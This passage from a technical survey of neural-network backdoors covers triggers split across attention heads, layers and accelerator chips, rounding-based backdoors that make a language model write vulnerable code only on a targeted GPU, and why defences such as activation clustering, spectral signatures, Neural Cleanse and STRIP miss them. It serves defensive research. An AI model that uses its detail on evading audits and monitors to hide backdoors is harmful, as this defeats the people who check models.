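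W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …,

where v_c is the pattern that piece c reads from the activations and u_c is where it writes the result. One matrix serves all the heads in a layer, so a single piece can write to several of them.

Suppose one component of a network splits a trigger signal equally among five heads. Disabling one head removes only 20% of the signal, which makes the detector look spread out, even though disabling that one component would remove the whole signal.

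The method looks for pieces such that the model needs as few of them as possible for any given input. Disabling any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations most likely to change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Several heads in one layer attended to the immediately preceding words, and the researchers traced much of this behaviour to one pair of pieces. Disabling one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words in all the heads that had strongly attended to them, while disabling other pieces of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect. Another pair directed most of the heads towards punctuation and other boundaries in the text. A detector for phrases such as "it is" was less widely spread, working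 mainly in one head with a small contribution from a second.

The same approach might show that Gaperon's ten strongest early heads share a few pieces, which would give a defender fewer things to disable. But each piece belongs to one matrix in one layer, so a detector spread over several layers would still involve several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues can group related pieces from different layers, but they rarely needed to in their analyses. They did not study a backdoor, and the Gaperon model is about 120 times larger than theirs.

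Their experiments also give a reason to distrust very small circuits. When the researchers looked for the pieces behind a particular prediction without the adversarial search, they found much smaller circuits that were often easy to interpret. Those circuits failed when the researchers disabled the supposedly irrelevant pieces in other combinations. An apparently complete map of a backdoor could fail in the same way if its makers tested only one way of disabling the rest of the model.

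## Backdoors divided between a model and its chip

An attacker can also move the payload out of the model and into the chip that runs it. Many cars, phones and other devices run neural networks on specialized chips called accelerators, and several companies may help design and make one chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. A few altered neurons produce unusually high activations when the trigger is present, and hidden circuits in the chip respond by changing the answer. Of the backdoors described so far, this one most fully separates detecting the trigger from changing the answer.

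### One image on two chips

Suppose the attacker has altered one neuron in the stop-sign classifier. A yellow square raises the neuron's activation to 9, while ordinary images leave it below 1. The neuron has almost no influence on the rest of the model.

On a clean chip, a stop sign with the yellow square gives the neuron an activation of 9. The later layers then give "stop" a score of 8 and "speed limit" a score of 3, so the model correctly answers "stop". On the modified chip, the model's calculations give the same numbers, but an added circuit compares the neuron's activation with a threshold of 5. Because 9 is higher, a second circuit adds 10 to the score for "speed limit", raising it to 13, and the model wrongly answers "speed limit". Without the square, the activation stays below the threshold and both chips give the same answer.

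The detector is therefore split between the model, which measures how strongly the square is present, and the chip, which makes the yes-or-no decision. The payload is entirely in the chip, so someone who has only the model file cannot see any misbehaviour, even if they have the trigger. In Amgain and colleagues' tests without the modified chip, at most 0.6% of triggered images received the attacker's label, and defences that examine only the model performed at about chance level.

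### One altered neuron or three

The simpler version of the attack alters one neuron in the first layer. It separates the detector from the payload, but the detector is not distributed, because all the evidence passes through that neuron.

The other version uses three neurons in three different layers, and the chip changes the answer only if all three activations exceed their thresholds. The detector is distributed, but the attacker has not split the input pattern, because all three neurons respond to the same square. The attack requires all three because some ordinary images also push a single neuron deep in the network over its threshold, while very few push all three over at once. The three signals still meet at one point in the chip, where a defender who could inspect the circuit would find them.

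In one test on CIFAR-10, raising the number of deep neurons from one to nine increased the attack's success rate from 74% to 97.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.3%. The higher success rate is surprising because all the neurons must meet their thresholds at once, so each added neuron is another condition that can fail. Success probably rose because the attacker can set lower thresholds when several neurons are required.

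The chip can also require two triggers at once, a condition that is hard to teach a model. In a preliminary experiment, Amgain and colleagues used two squares in different corners of the image, each with its own neuron. When the chip required both, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with either square alone and 100% of the time with the two together. Walmer and colleagues needed counter-examples and specially designed patches to get close to this with training alone. The chip could also require triggers in a certain order, or wait until it has processed a set number of inputs, but the reported results cover only the AND and OR conditions.

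### Success rates and the size of the circuits

Amgain and colleagues tested one network design on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two designs on each of the other datasets. The table gives the range across designs and the largest drop in clean accuracy across all versions of the attack.

| Dataset | Attack success, one neuron | Attack success, three neurons | Largest fall in clean accuracy |
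|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 96.8% to 97.0% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.6% to 96.0% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 100% | 93.0% to 97.0% | 2.8 points |

Clean accuracy was the same with and without the modified chip, so the loss comes from the altered weights, and the circuits rarely, if ever, act on ordinary images.

The added circuits take up at most 0.10% more chip area. They increase power use by at most 0.05% in two of the three accelerator designs, but by 1.14% (one neuron) or 3.39% (three neurons) in the third. The circuits are the same size in every design, but the third accelerator uses only 0.7 milliwatts, compared with 186.7 for the largest, so they add a much bigger share to its power use. These figures are estimates from chip-design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

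### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker has to influence both the model and the custom hardware that runs it. Amgain and colleagues consider two ways to do this. In the first, the customer downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, then sends it to a dishonest manufacturer. In the second, the customer trains a clean model, and the manufacturer alters both the model and the chip. They don't consider attacks on general-purpose processors or commercial GPUs.

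These assumptions are demanding, especially in the first case, where whoever altered the public model must be working with the company the customer later chooses. The second case needs only one dishonest company, but the split is less useful there. Its main advantage is that the altered model can pass an inspection, and this customer trusts the model and does not inspect it.

An attacker who controls the chip may not need to change the model file. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, modified a commercial accelerator design so that it replaces 30 of a traffic-sign model's weights, or 0.069%, while the model is running. The system then reads stop signs that carry the trigger as right-of-way signs. A cryptographic check of the model file would miss the attack because the file is unchanged. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the circuit and later to load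 the replacement weights into a device in use, because the manufacturer usually doesn't know which model the chip will run.

### Whether a hardware test would find the circuits

The *HAMLOCK* abstract calls the hidden circuits undetectable, but Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests on them. They argue that testers are very unlikely to produce the rare activations by chance, and that normal variation between chips would mask the extra power and area. Both arguments are plausible, but researchers should still test whether the 3.39% increase in power is detectable.

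One established method compares microscope images of a finished chip with its design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found every change they sought in chips with feature sizes of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, but missed three subtle changes at 28 nanometres. They wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million circuit blocks. The *HAMLOCK* estimates assume 45 nanometres, within the range where this method worked well.

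*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the original layout is trustworthy. Its method could therefore catch a factory that adds backdoor circuits to someone else's design, but not a design company that put them in the layout, because the chip would match that layout.

Customers often have no layout to compare their chip with. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, point out that most tests for malicious circuits need either access to the design or a chip known to be clean. Their method instead uses a published design of a similar processor to work out which internal events are rare, then generates programs that cause them. On two other processors, it activated more than 80% of the possible triggers built from the rarest events. They did not test it on accelerators, where the rare event may depend on a particular pattern in an image.

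### Ordinary chips that disagree

A backdoor can depend on the chip even when nobody has tampered with the hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) exploited rounding differences between unmodified Nvidia GPUs, the same kind of differences that the compiler attack used. In their example, a calculation whose exact result is 1 gives about 0.99999994 on one GPU and 0.99999905 on another.

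One attack alters an image classifier so that a chosen image is almost exactly tied between two labels, and differences in rounding between two GPUs decide which label it gets. The trigger has two parts, a particular image and a particular device. The same image gets the correct label on the other device, and other images behave normally on both. Unlike a visible patch such as a yellow square, this trigger cannot be added to a new image. The attacker must choose the affected images in advance, and the method no longer worked well with more than four images per model.

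Möller and colleagues tested three classifiers on five GPU set-ups. Averaged over each GPU's pairings, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. This excludes one pairing in one classifier, where the attack could not work because both set-ups produced identical numbers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. When the attack had to make exactly one device give the wrong label while all the others stayed correct, it succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

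To find where the disagreement began, the researchers ran the first layers on one GPU, copied the activations to another and finished the calculation there. In two of the classifiers, small differences from many layers added up until the label changed. In the third, the first layer contributed most on some pairs of GPUs. The part of the trigger condition that depends on the device can therefore be spread over the whole network, even though the attacker did not place a detector in each layer.

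One step of further training on clean images left between 0% and 6% of these backdoors working. Changing the number of images processed together stopped some backdoors completely but barely affected others.

*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models and removed the need to choose inputs in advance. The first stage of training amplifies the rounding differences into a clear internal signal of which platform the model is running on, and the second ties the model's behaviour to that signal. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the targeted GPU and 15.7% on the GPU that an auditor would use. The rate was 11.8% before the second stage, so an auditor would probably see a model only slightly worse than normal.

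The signal was again easy to disrupt. In a simpler version, where the model outputs an invisible marker for each platform, the markers were correct on both platforms for 100% of prompts. This fell below 1% when the researchers removed the smallest 10% of the weights or switched to more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Higher precision probably helped because it changed the rounding the attacker had prepared for. It does not stop all such backdoors, since Möller and colleagues built working ones for 32-bit models. Loose and colleagues did not test an attacker who anticipated these defences.

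### Testing the system that people use

All of these attacks can pass a test of the model file, either because the file contains no payload or because the tester runs it on a different device. Testing the complete system, including the chip, compiler and number format, can reveal wrong answers that the model would not give elsewhere, but only if the tester reproduces whatever activates the backdoor.

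| Attack | What the attacker changes | What a test of the system must include |
|---|---|---|
| *HAMLOCK* | Model and chip | The modified chip and an image with the trigger |
| *Evil from Within* | Chip | The chip after the attacker has loaded the weights, and an image with the trigger |
| *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* | Model | The targeted device and a chosen image |
| *FloatDoor* | Model | The targeted platform and a suitable task |

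The most direct test is to run the same inputs on the deployed system and on a trusted computer, then compare the answers. This is particularly promising when a manufacturer has altered a customer's own model. If accuracy on ImageNet falls by 2.8 percentage points, at least 28 of every 1,000 answers must have changed, so the customer could notice the tampering without knowing the trigger. Converting a model to run on a chip also legitimately changes some answers, so the customer would need to know how much disagreement to expect.

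If the downloaded file already contained the altered neurons, the two systems' outputs would agree on ordinary images. A defender could then look for small patterns that strongly activate individual neurons, add those patterns to test images and compare the outputs again. This method appears to be untested, but it could work well against the one-neuron version because the first layer responds directly to the pattern.

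Agreement on a sample of inputs proves little about other inputs, which is why Chen and colleagues, in their work on compilers, call it "observable" equivalence. General-purpose detectors can't replace the right test inputs either. Amgain and colleagues ran STRIP and a newer detector on the complete system, and both scored between 0.37 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. As with the two-part triggers, STRIP may damage the square trigger when it mixes images.

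Short tests can miss a backdoor that activates only after the chip has processed a set number of inputs. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, planted a circuit that counts processed images and ran it on a real reconfigurable chip. In its most damaging form, the circuit acts from the fifth image onwards, and it reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%. The standard checking tool missed it because the tool tests a single input and resets the counter each time. A longer test would have exposed this version, but an attacker could set the count to a million.

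Checks therefore need to continue while the system is in use. Swarup Bhunia, who worked on *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that an effective defence could combine inspecting the manufactured chip with monitoring the model's internal behaviour at runtime. A simpler form of monitoring would send a random 1% of live inputs to a trusted computer of a different type and compare the answers. If an attacker used the trigger 300 times, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one use was checked. This could catch a malicious chip or a device-dependent backdoor, but not an ordinary backdoor in the weights, which would give the same wrong answer on both machines.

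## Why activation-based defences miss split triggers, and when they do not

An activation-based defence runs inputs through a suspect model and looks for signs of a backdoor in the activations. Childress and colleagues write that activation clustering, the best-known such method, "frequently" fails against distributed triggers. Some causes of failure affect undivided backdoors just as badly. The defender's data may contain no triggered input, or a probe may measure the wrong direction. Splitting a backdoor adds two more causes. Each partial signal can look normal by itself, and the payload can lie outside the model.

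### Sorting training data by its activations

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed their method for people who train a model on data they don't fully trust. The defender needs the whole training set, including any poisoned examples, but no examples known to be clean. Suppose someone has added stop signs with a yellow square to the stop-sign classifier's training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The method works like this:

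1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the final scores.
3. Take all the images with one label, such as "speed limit", and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Divide these images into two groups, so that each image is close to the average of its own group.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

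The last step is necessary because the method always produces two groups, even from clean data. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst about 70 to 30, so a very small group is suspicious. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new model without one of the groups and then use it to classify that group. The new model should still classify genuine speed-limit signs correctly, but it will label the poisoned images as stop signs.

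The method assumes that the model reaches the same label for different reasons, and that the difference is visible in the last hidden layer. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the raw pixels. It also sorted every image correctly when they poisoned the warning-sign class with both stop signs and speed-limit signs. However, a quick check of how well two groups fit the data scored 0.09 for both the poisoned and clean versions of the warning-sign class.

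### Looking for one unusual direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of data but a different statistic. For each label, they average the activations, subtract this average from every example, and find the direction v along which the results vary most. The outlier score of example i is

τ_i = ((r_i − r_mean) · v)²,

where r_i is its activations and r_mean is the average. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted, and trains a new model on the rest.

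On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After the removal step, the new models usually misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a model trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart on average:

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the label's examples and σ limits how much each group varies in any direction. If 10% are poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart. If 1% are, the distance rises to 24.5σ. The method can work at shorter distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Attackers can operate at such low rates: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a recent attempt to improve the method for models that process program code, reports 100% attack success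 with only 1% of the data poisoned.

An attacker can also violate this condition without splitting a trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose activations lie close to those of clean ones. The researchers ran the defence on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, specified which class to examine and let it select 135 images. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case.

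Both methods also require the training data, so they are little help to someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Removing quiet neurons and training probes

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The defender needs the model and some trusted clean inputs, but no triggered ones. They measure how active each neuron is on the clean inputs, remove the least active neurons until accuracy starts to drop, and train the model briefly on clean data to recover the lost accuracy. The method assumes the neurons that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean inputs.

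*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that pruning and then fine-tuning the network eliminated most of the targeted backdoors tested. The success rate of an untargeted attack on traffic signs fell from 99% to 29%, and that of a version designed to withstand pruning fell from 90% to 37%.

A strict AND may make the backdoor easier to prune. A neuron that fires only when all four marks are on the sign is inactive on nearly every clean image, so it should be among the first pruned. Removing any one necessary part also stops the backdoor. Splitting a detector protects it from pruning only if every necessary part is also active on clean inputs, as with the attention heads that handle both triggers and ordinary language. Pruning neurons does not affect an architectural detector made of fixed operations.

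A backdoor may remain even when attack success drops. Childress and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had apparently lost a backdoor quickly relearned it from a small amount of poisoned data.

An activation probe needs labelled examples of whatever the defender wants to find. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b))),

where a is the activations, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that p is near 1 for one kind of example and near 0 for the other. The probe measures only one direction, w. If the defender has no triggered examples, they have to train it on something related and hope that the trigger uses the same direction. The French probes described earlier missed the language-switching trigger in this way.

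### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger instead of a cluster of activations. The defender needs the model and some clean inputs. For each label, the method gradually adjusts a patch to find the smallest one that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If the model has a backdoor, one label should need an unusually small patch.

*BELT* (2023) gives the formula for the final comparison:

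anomaly index = |smallest patch − median patch| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. Suppose the median patch for ten labels covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and the smallest patch covers 20. The index is 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4. Anything above 2 counts as a probable backdoor. The method is still in use: *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes an attack on models that turn images into activations for other systems, includes a version of it among its tests.

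Neural Cleanse can still detect a trigger that has been split in two, because it looks for unusually small triggers. If a yellow square and a blue dot cover nine pixels each, the pair covers only 18. The search is a bigger problem for the defender, because it works only if small improvements to the patch measurably change the model's scores. With a clean AND detector, the scores don't change until both marks are nearly complete. Training often produces detectors that also respond weakly to incomplete marks, and these are easier to find.

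*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes triggers hidden in several colour channels of an image. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave a highest anomaly index of 0.81 for one version of the attack, 1.65 for another and 1.32 for a clean model, all too low to be flagged. On a dataset with more classes, it flagged the second version but failed to reconstruct the true triggers for two labels. Because the triggers were also nearly invisible, these results do not show how much splitting them across channels helped the attack evade detection.

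### Blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (2019) introduced the test described earlier, in which the defender blends a suspect input with clean images. It needs only the model's outputs. The statistic is the entropy of each prediction,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the probability the model gives to label k. A prediction spread evenly over four labels has an entropy of 2 bits, and a completely certain one has an entropy of 0. STRIP flags inputs whose entropy stays low on average, because a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label whatever else is in the picture.

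STRIP can therefore detect a trigger only if the trigger survives the blending. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP on 20 images with and without an architectural backdoor's trigger. The entropies were very similar, and STRIP flagged none of the images. Blending would probably destroy an invisible trigger even if a single component detected it. Blending can also stop a strict AND trigger from firing by spoiling just one of its parts.

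### When the data contains no triggered input

Clustering and spectral signatures work by finding poisoned examples, so they cannot work when there are none. Langford and colleagues' detector did not activate during training, so the ordinary layers of their backdoored and clean networks produced identical activations on the training images. No statistic computed from those activations could distinguish the two networks.

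Childress and colleagues give this explanation elsewhere in their survey. It is much stronger than the claim that clustering fails because a trigger is distributed, and it applies equally to the checkerboard backdoor, whose detector is in one place.

It also covers two of their three examples of distributed triggers. An attacker can add the batch gates to a finished model, so the training data contains no trace of them. TrojanNet's training data includes examples of the secret task, but the attacker supplies the model and would not hand those examples over. A customer who clustered the public task's examples would see only the public model.

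The graph attack, by contrast, poisons the training data, so a defender could try activation clustering. Chen and colleagues, who designed the attack, tested models built to resist manipulation and defences that alter the graph, but not activation clustering. The explanation-based defence E-SAGE reduced attack success from 88.9% to 41.5% on the film dataset and from 92.9% to 74.0% on the author dataset. On the paper dataset, attack success rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. With a harsher defence, which also discards the labels of nodes with suspicious edges, attack success on the author dataset rose to 97.5% and the clean score fell from 88.6% to 66.4%.

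The survey cites a 2018 paper for its claim about clustering. That paper reports almost perfect detection and tests no trigger that requires several parts, so it does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Activation clustering can miss triggers even when the data includes triggered inputs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act like triggers in models nobody poisoned. Adding images with these patterns to clean ones produced clustering scores that overlapped with those of entirely clean sets. This is probably because the patterns exploit features the model already associates with the target label, so there is no separate trigger feature for clustering to find.

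### When each activation looks normal by itself

Suppose 1,000 training images have the label "speed limit", and 100 of them are stop signs with the trigger. Two activations, each either +1 or −1, always differ on genuine speed-limit signs and always match on triggered images.

| First activation | Second activation | Clean images | Triggered images | Spectral outlier score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
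| +1 | −1 | 450 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 450 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +1 |

Each activation is +1 on half the clean images and half the triggered ones, so a defender who examined either activation alone would see no difference. Clean and triggered images also have the same average activations, so the condition in Tran and colleagues' proof cannot hold.

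The spectral method does worse than guessing here. The images vary most along the line between the two clean patterns, so every clean image gets a score of 2 and every triggered image gets 0. Removing the 150 highest-scoring images would delete 150 clean images and keep all 100 poisoned ones. Clustering would split the images into two groups of 500, each with 450 clean images and 50 triggered ones. An unpoisoned class would also split evenly. A linear probe, even one trained on triggered examples, could catch only half of the triggered images without also flagging clean ones.

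Multiplying the two activations separates the images perfectly. The information is there, but only in the combination.

This case is deliberately difficult, and a strict AND trigger, which needs every partial signal at once, is easier to detect. If each signal fires on 5% of clean images and on every triggered image, then in a set of 900 clean and 100 triggered images it fires on 145 images, 45 of them clean. That is nearly three times the normal rate, so a defender who knows the normal rate could notice the increase in a single activation.

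The situation changes when triggered inputs are rare, as they usually are once a model is in use. Suppose one image in 10,000 is triggered. By the earlier figures, for every 10,000 images, an alarm on a single partial signal would go off about 500 times on clean images, while an alarm on all four would do so about 0.06 times. The defender can easily recognise the signals together, but only after learning which ones to combine.

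Ma and colleagues describe ABS as a defence that raises one neuron's activation at a time, holds the rest of the layer fixed, and checks for a large jump in one label's score. Because it tests neurons individually, it would miss those that carry only one partial signal of a strict AND trigger, but it could still find a neuron that combines the signals.

### When the payload is outside the model

*HAMLOCK*, which puts the payload in the chip, has the best measurements of what splitting achieves. Amgain and colleagues ran most of their tests on the model alone, as a customer or model-sharing site might. They also tested the same defences against DFBA, an earlier attack that keeps the whole backdoor in the model's weights, so the results for split and undivided backdoors can be compared.

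Besides Neural Cleanse and STRIP, they used three newer methods. MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models from their outputs on selected inputs. TED follows an input through the layers and compares its activations with those of each class. IBD-PSC amplifies some of the model's weights and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. In the table, a decimal score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

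| Split backdoor | Defence | Split backdoor's result | Undivided backdoor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HAMLOCK*, model only | Neural Cleanse | 0% of models detected | 0% of models detected |
| *HAMLOCK*, model only | MNTD | 0% of models detected | 0% of models detected |
| *HAMLOCK*, model only | TED | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| *HAMLOCK*, model only | IBD-PSC | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
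| *HAMLOCK*, with the chip | STRIP | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.63 |

Only TED and IBD-PSC did much better on the undivided backdoor than on the split one. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and STRIP largely missed both, so their failure on *HAMLOCK* is poor evidence that splitting helped it evade detection. The weight-based classifiers missed Walmer and colleagues' patch-and-word backdoors about as often as undivided ones, so those misses are poor evidence too.

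The results for TED and IBD-PSC do show a benefit for the attacker, because without the malicious chip the model labels a triggered stop sign correctly and these methods have no misbehaviour to find. Neural Cleanse has the same problem, because no patch produces the attacker's label.

The trigger still leaves a trace in the activations, most obviously in the one-neuron version. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who inspected individual first-layer neurons might notice it, which is partly why they designed the three-neuron version. They did not test either version against such an inspection.

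Fine-pruning did little to stop either attack. The one-neuron attack kept its 100% success rate, but only after the researchers had adapted it to survive pruning. Outside the handwritten-digit dataset, the three-neuron attack succeeded 93.0% to 97.0% of the time before pruning and 90.8% to 96.5% afterwards, although the paper's text reports that success stayed at 100% in every setting. In one ImageNet model, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by about six percentage points without weakening the one-neuron attack.

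Further training worked no better, even when the defender had real triggered images with the correct labels. The attack still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. The model already classified those images correctly, so training had almost no errors to correct.

A defender could instead search for a trigger on the complete system. Childress and colleagues describe DeBackdoor, a newer relative of Neural Cleanse that needs only a model's answers and very little clean data. It tries many possible shapes, patches and blended patterns, and reportedly detects ordinary backdoors almost perfectly. A defender could therefore run it on a finished chip, though Amgain and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

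### Whether composite triggers remain detectable

Ma and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to the survey. They write that the best existing defences can still detect distributed triggers and composite triggers, which combine features of two classes. Their reason is that both kinds of trigger work on any image of an affected class, and most defences depend on statistics computed for each class.

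One test used a backdoor that makes a digit classifier label an image "2" when it combines half of a 0 with half of a 1. The defence was Beatrix, a 2023 method that compares inputs using Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of activations. Beatrix caught 87.3% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. It also identified "2" as the attacker's target label.

This is the clearest measured success against a trigger with more than one part. It fits the example above, where only the product of the activations revealed the backdoor. But it is one test on a very easy dataset, and the backdoored model classified only 86.1% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the model with Ma and colleagues' own backdoor. A badly planted backdoor may be easier to detect. Ma and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on a distributed trigger.

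In tests by the backdoor's own designers, none of 11 defences reliably stopped a backdoor that needs both an ordinary feature, such as a smile, and a planted mark. The number of parts therefore matters less than whether the defender's test images include all of them.

More generally, a backdoor that is entirely inside a model should be detectable from its activations. Its partial signals must eventually change the same output, so their effects have to combine somewhere in the model. At that point, a triggered stop sign must produce different activations from the same sign without the trigger.

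Activation clustering compares triggered stop signs with genuine speed-limit signs, because both have the label "speed limit" in the training data. If the backdoor makes their activations similar by the last hidden layer, clustering cannot separate them. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that this happens even with simple backdoors such as *BadNets*. However, the 2018 clustering results on *BadNets*-style poisoning were almost perfect, so it does not always happen.

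Comparing several layers avoids some of this difficulty. A triggered stop sign may look like a stop sign in the early layers and a speed-limit sign in the later ones, and that change is suspicious. TED checks for such changes, which may explain its good results on DFBA. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend examining several layers when a backdoor's effects are spread out. However, their examples are image warps, frequency patterns and style changes, each of which is a single trigger that affects many layers rather than a set of signals that must occur together.

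In language models, too, a composite trigger like that of Huang and colleagues left a strong trace in some attention heads. These successes don't guarantee that a fixed monitor will detect such triggers, because an attacker who knows how the monitor works may be able to train a model whose activations it classifies as normal.

### Defences that nobody has tested on interleaved paths

Interleaved paths match the survey's definition most closely, but no one appears to have published a test of them against activation clustering, spectral signatures, fine-pruning, activation probes, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS, Beatrix or TED. Childress and colleagues acknowledge that public collections of backdoored models rarely include structural backdoors, and call for models with several hidden branches that each look harmless.

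Any method that looks for the trigger's effect on activations but has only clean inputs should fail against a well-made interleaved backdoor, just as it would against a backdoor with a separate path. Neural Cleanse's success would depend on how sharp the entry detector is, since a very sharp detector gives the search no gradient to follow.

A defender should have a much better chance of detecting the backdoor when the input contains the trigger. Each relay has to detect an alteration after it has passed through learned layers, so the alteration cannot be too faint. A method that follows activations from layer to layer could look for it at every hop. Briglia and colleagues' monitor works roughly like this, but they did not test it on an alteration spread over several layers.

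A useful experiment would put the same trigger and payload into two copies of a network, one with a separate path and the other with an interleaved path. Researchers could run each defence on both copies, with and without triggered inputs, then repeat the tests with one hop disabled. The difference between the copies would show how much the interleaving itself protects the backdoor, which existing measurements cannot show.
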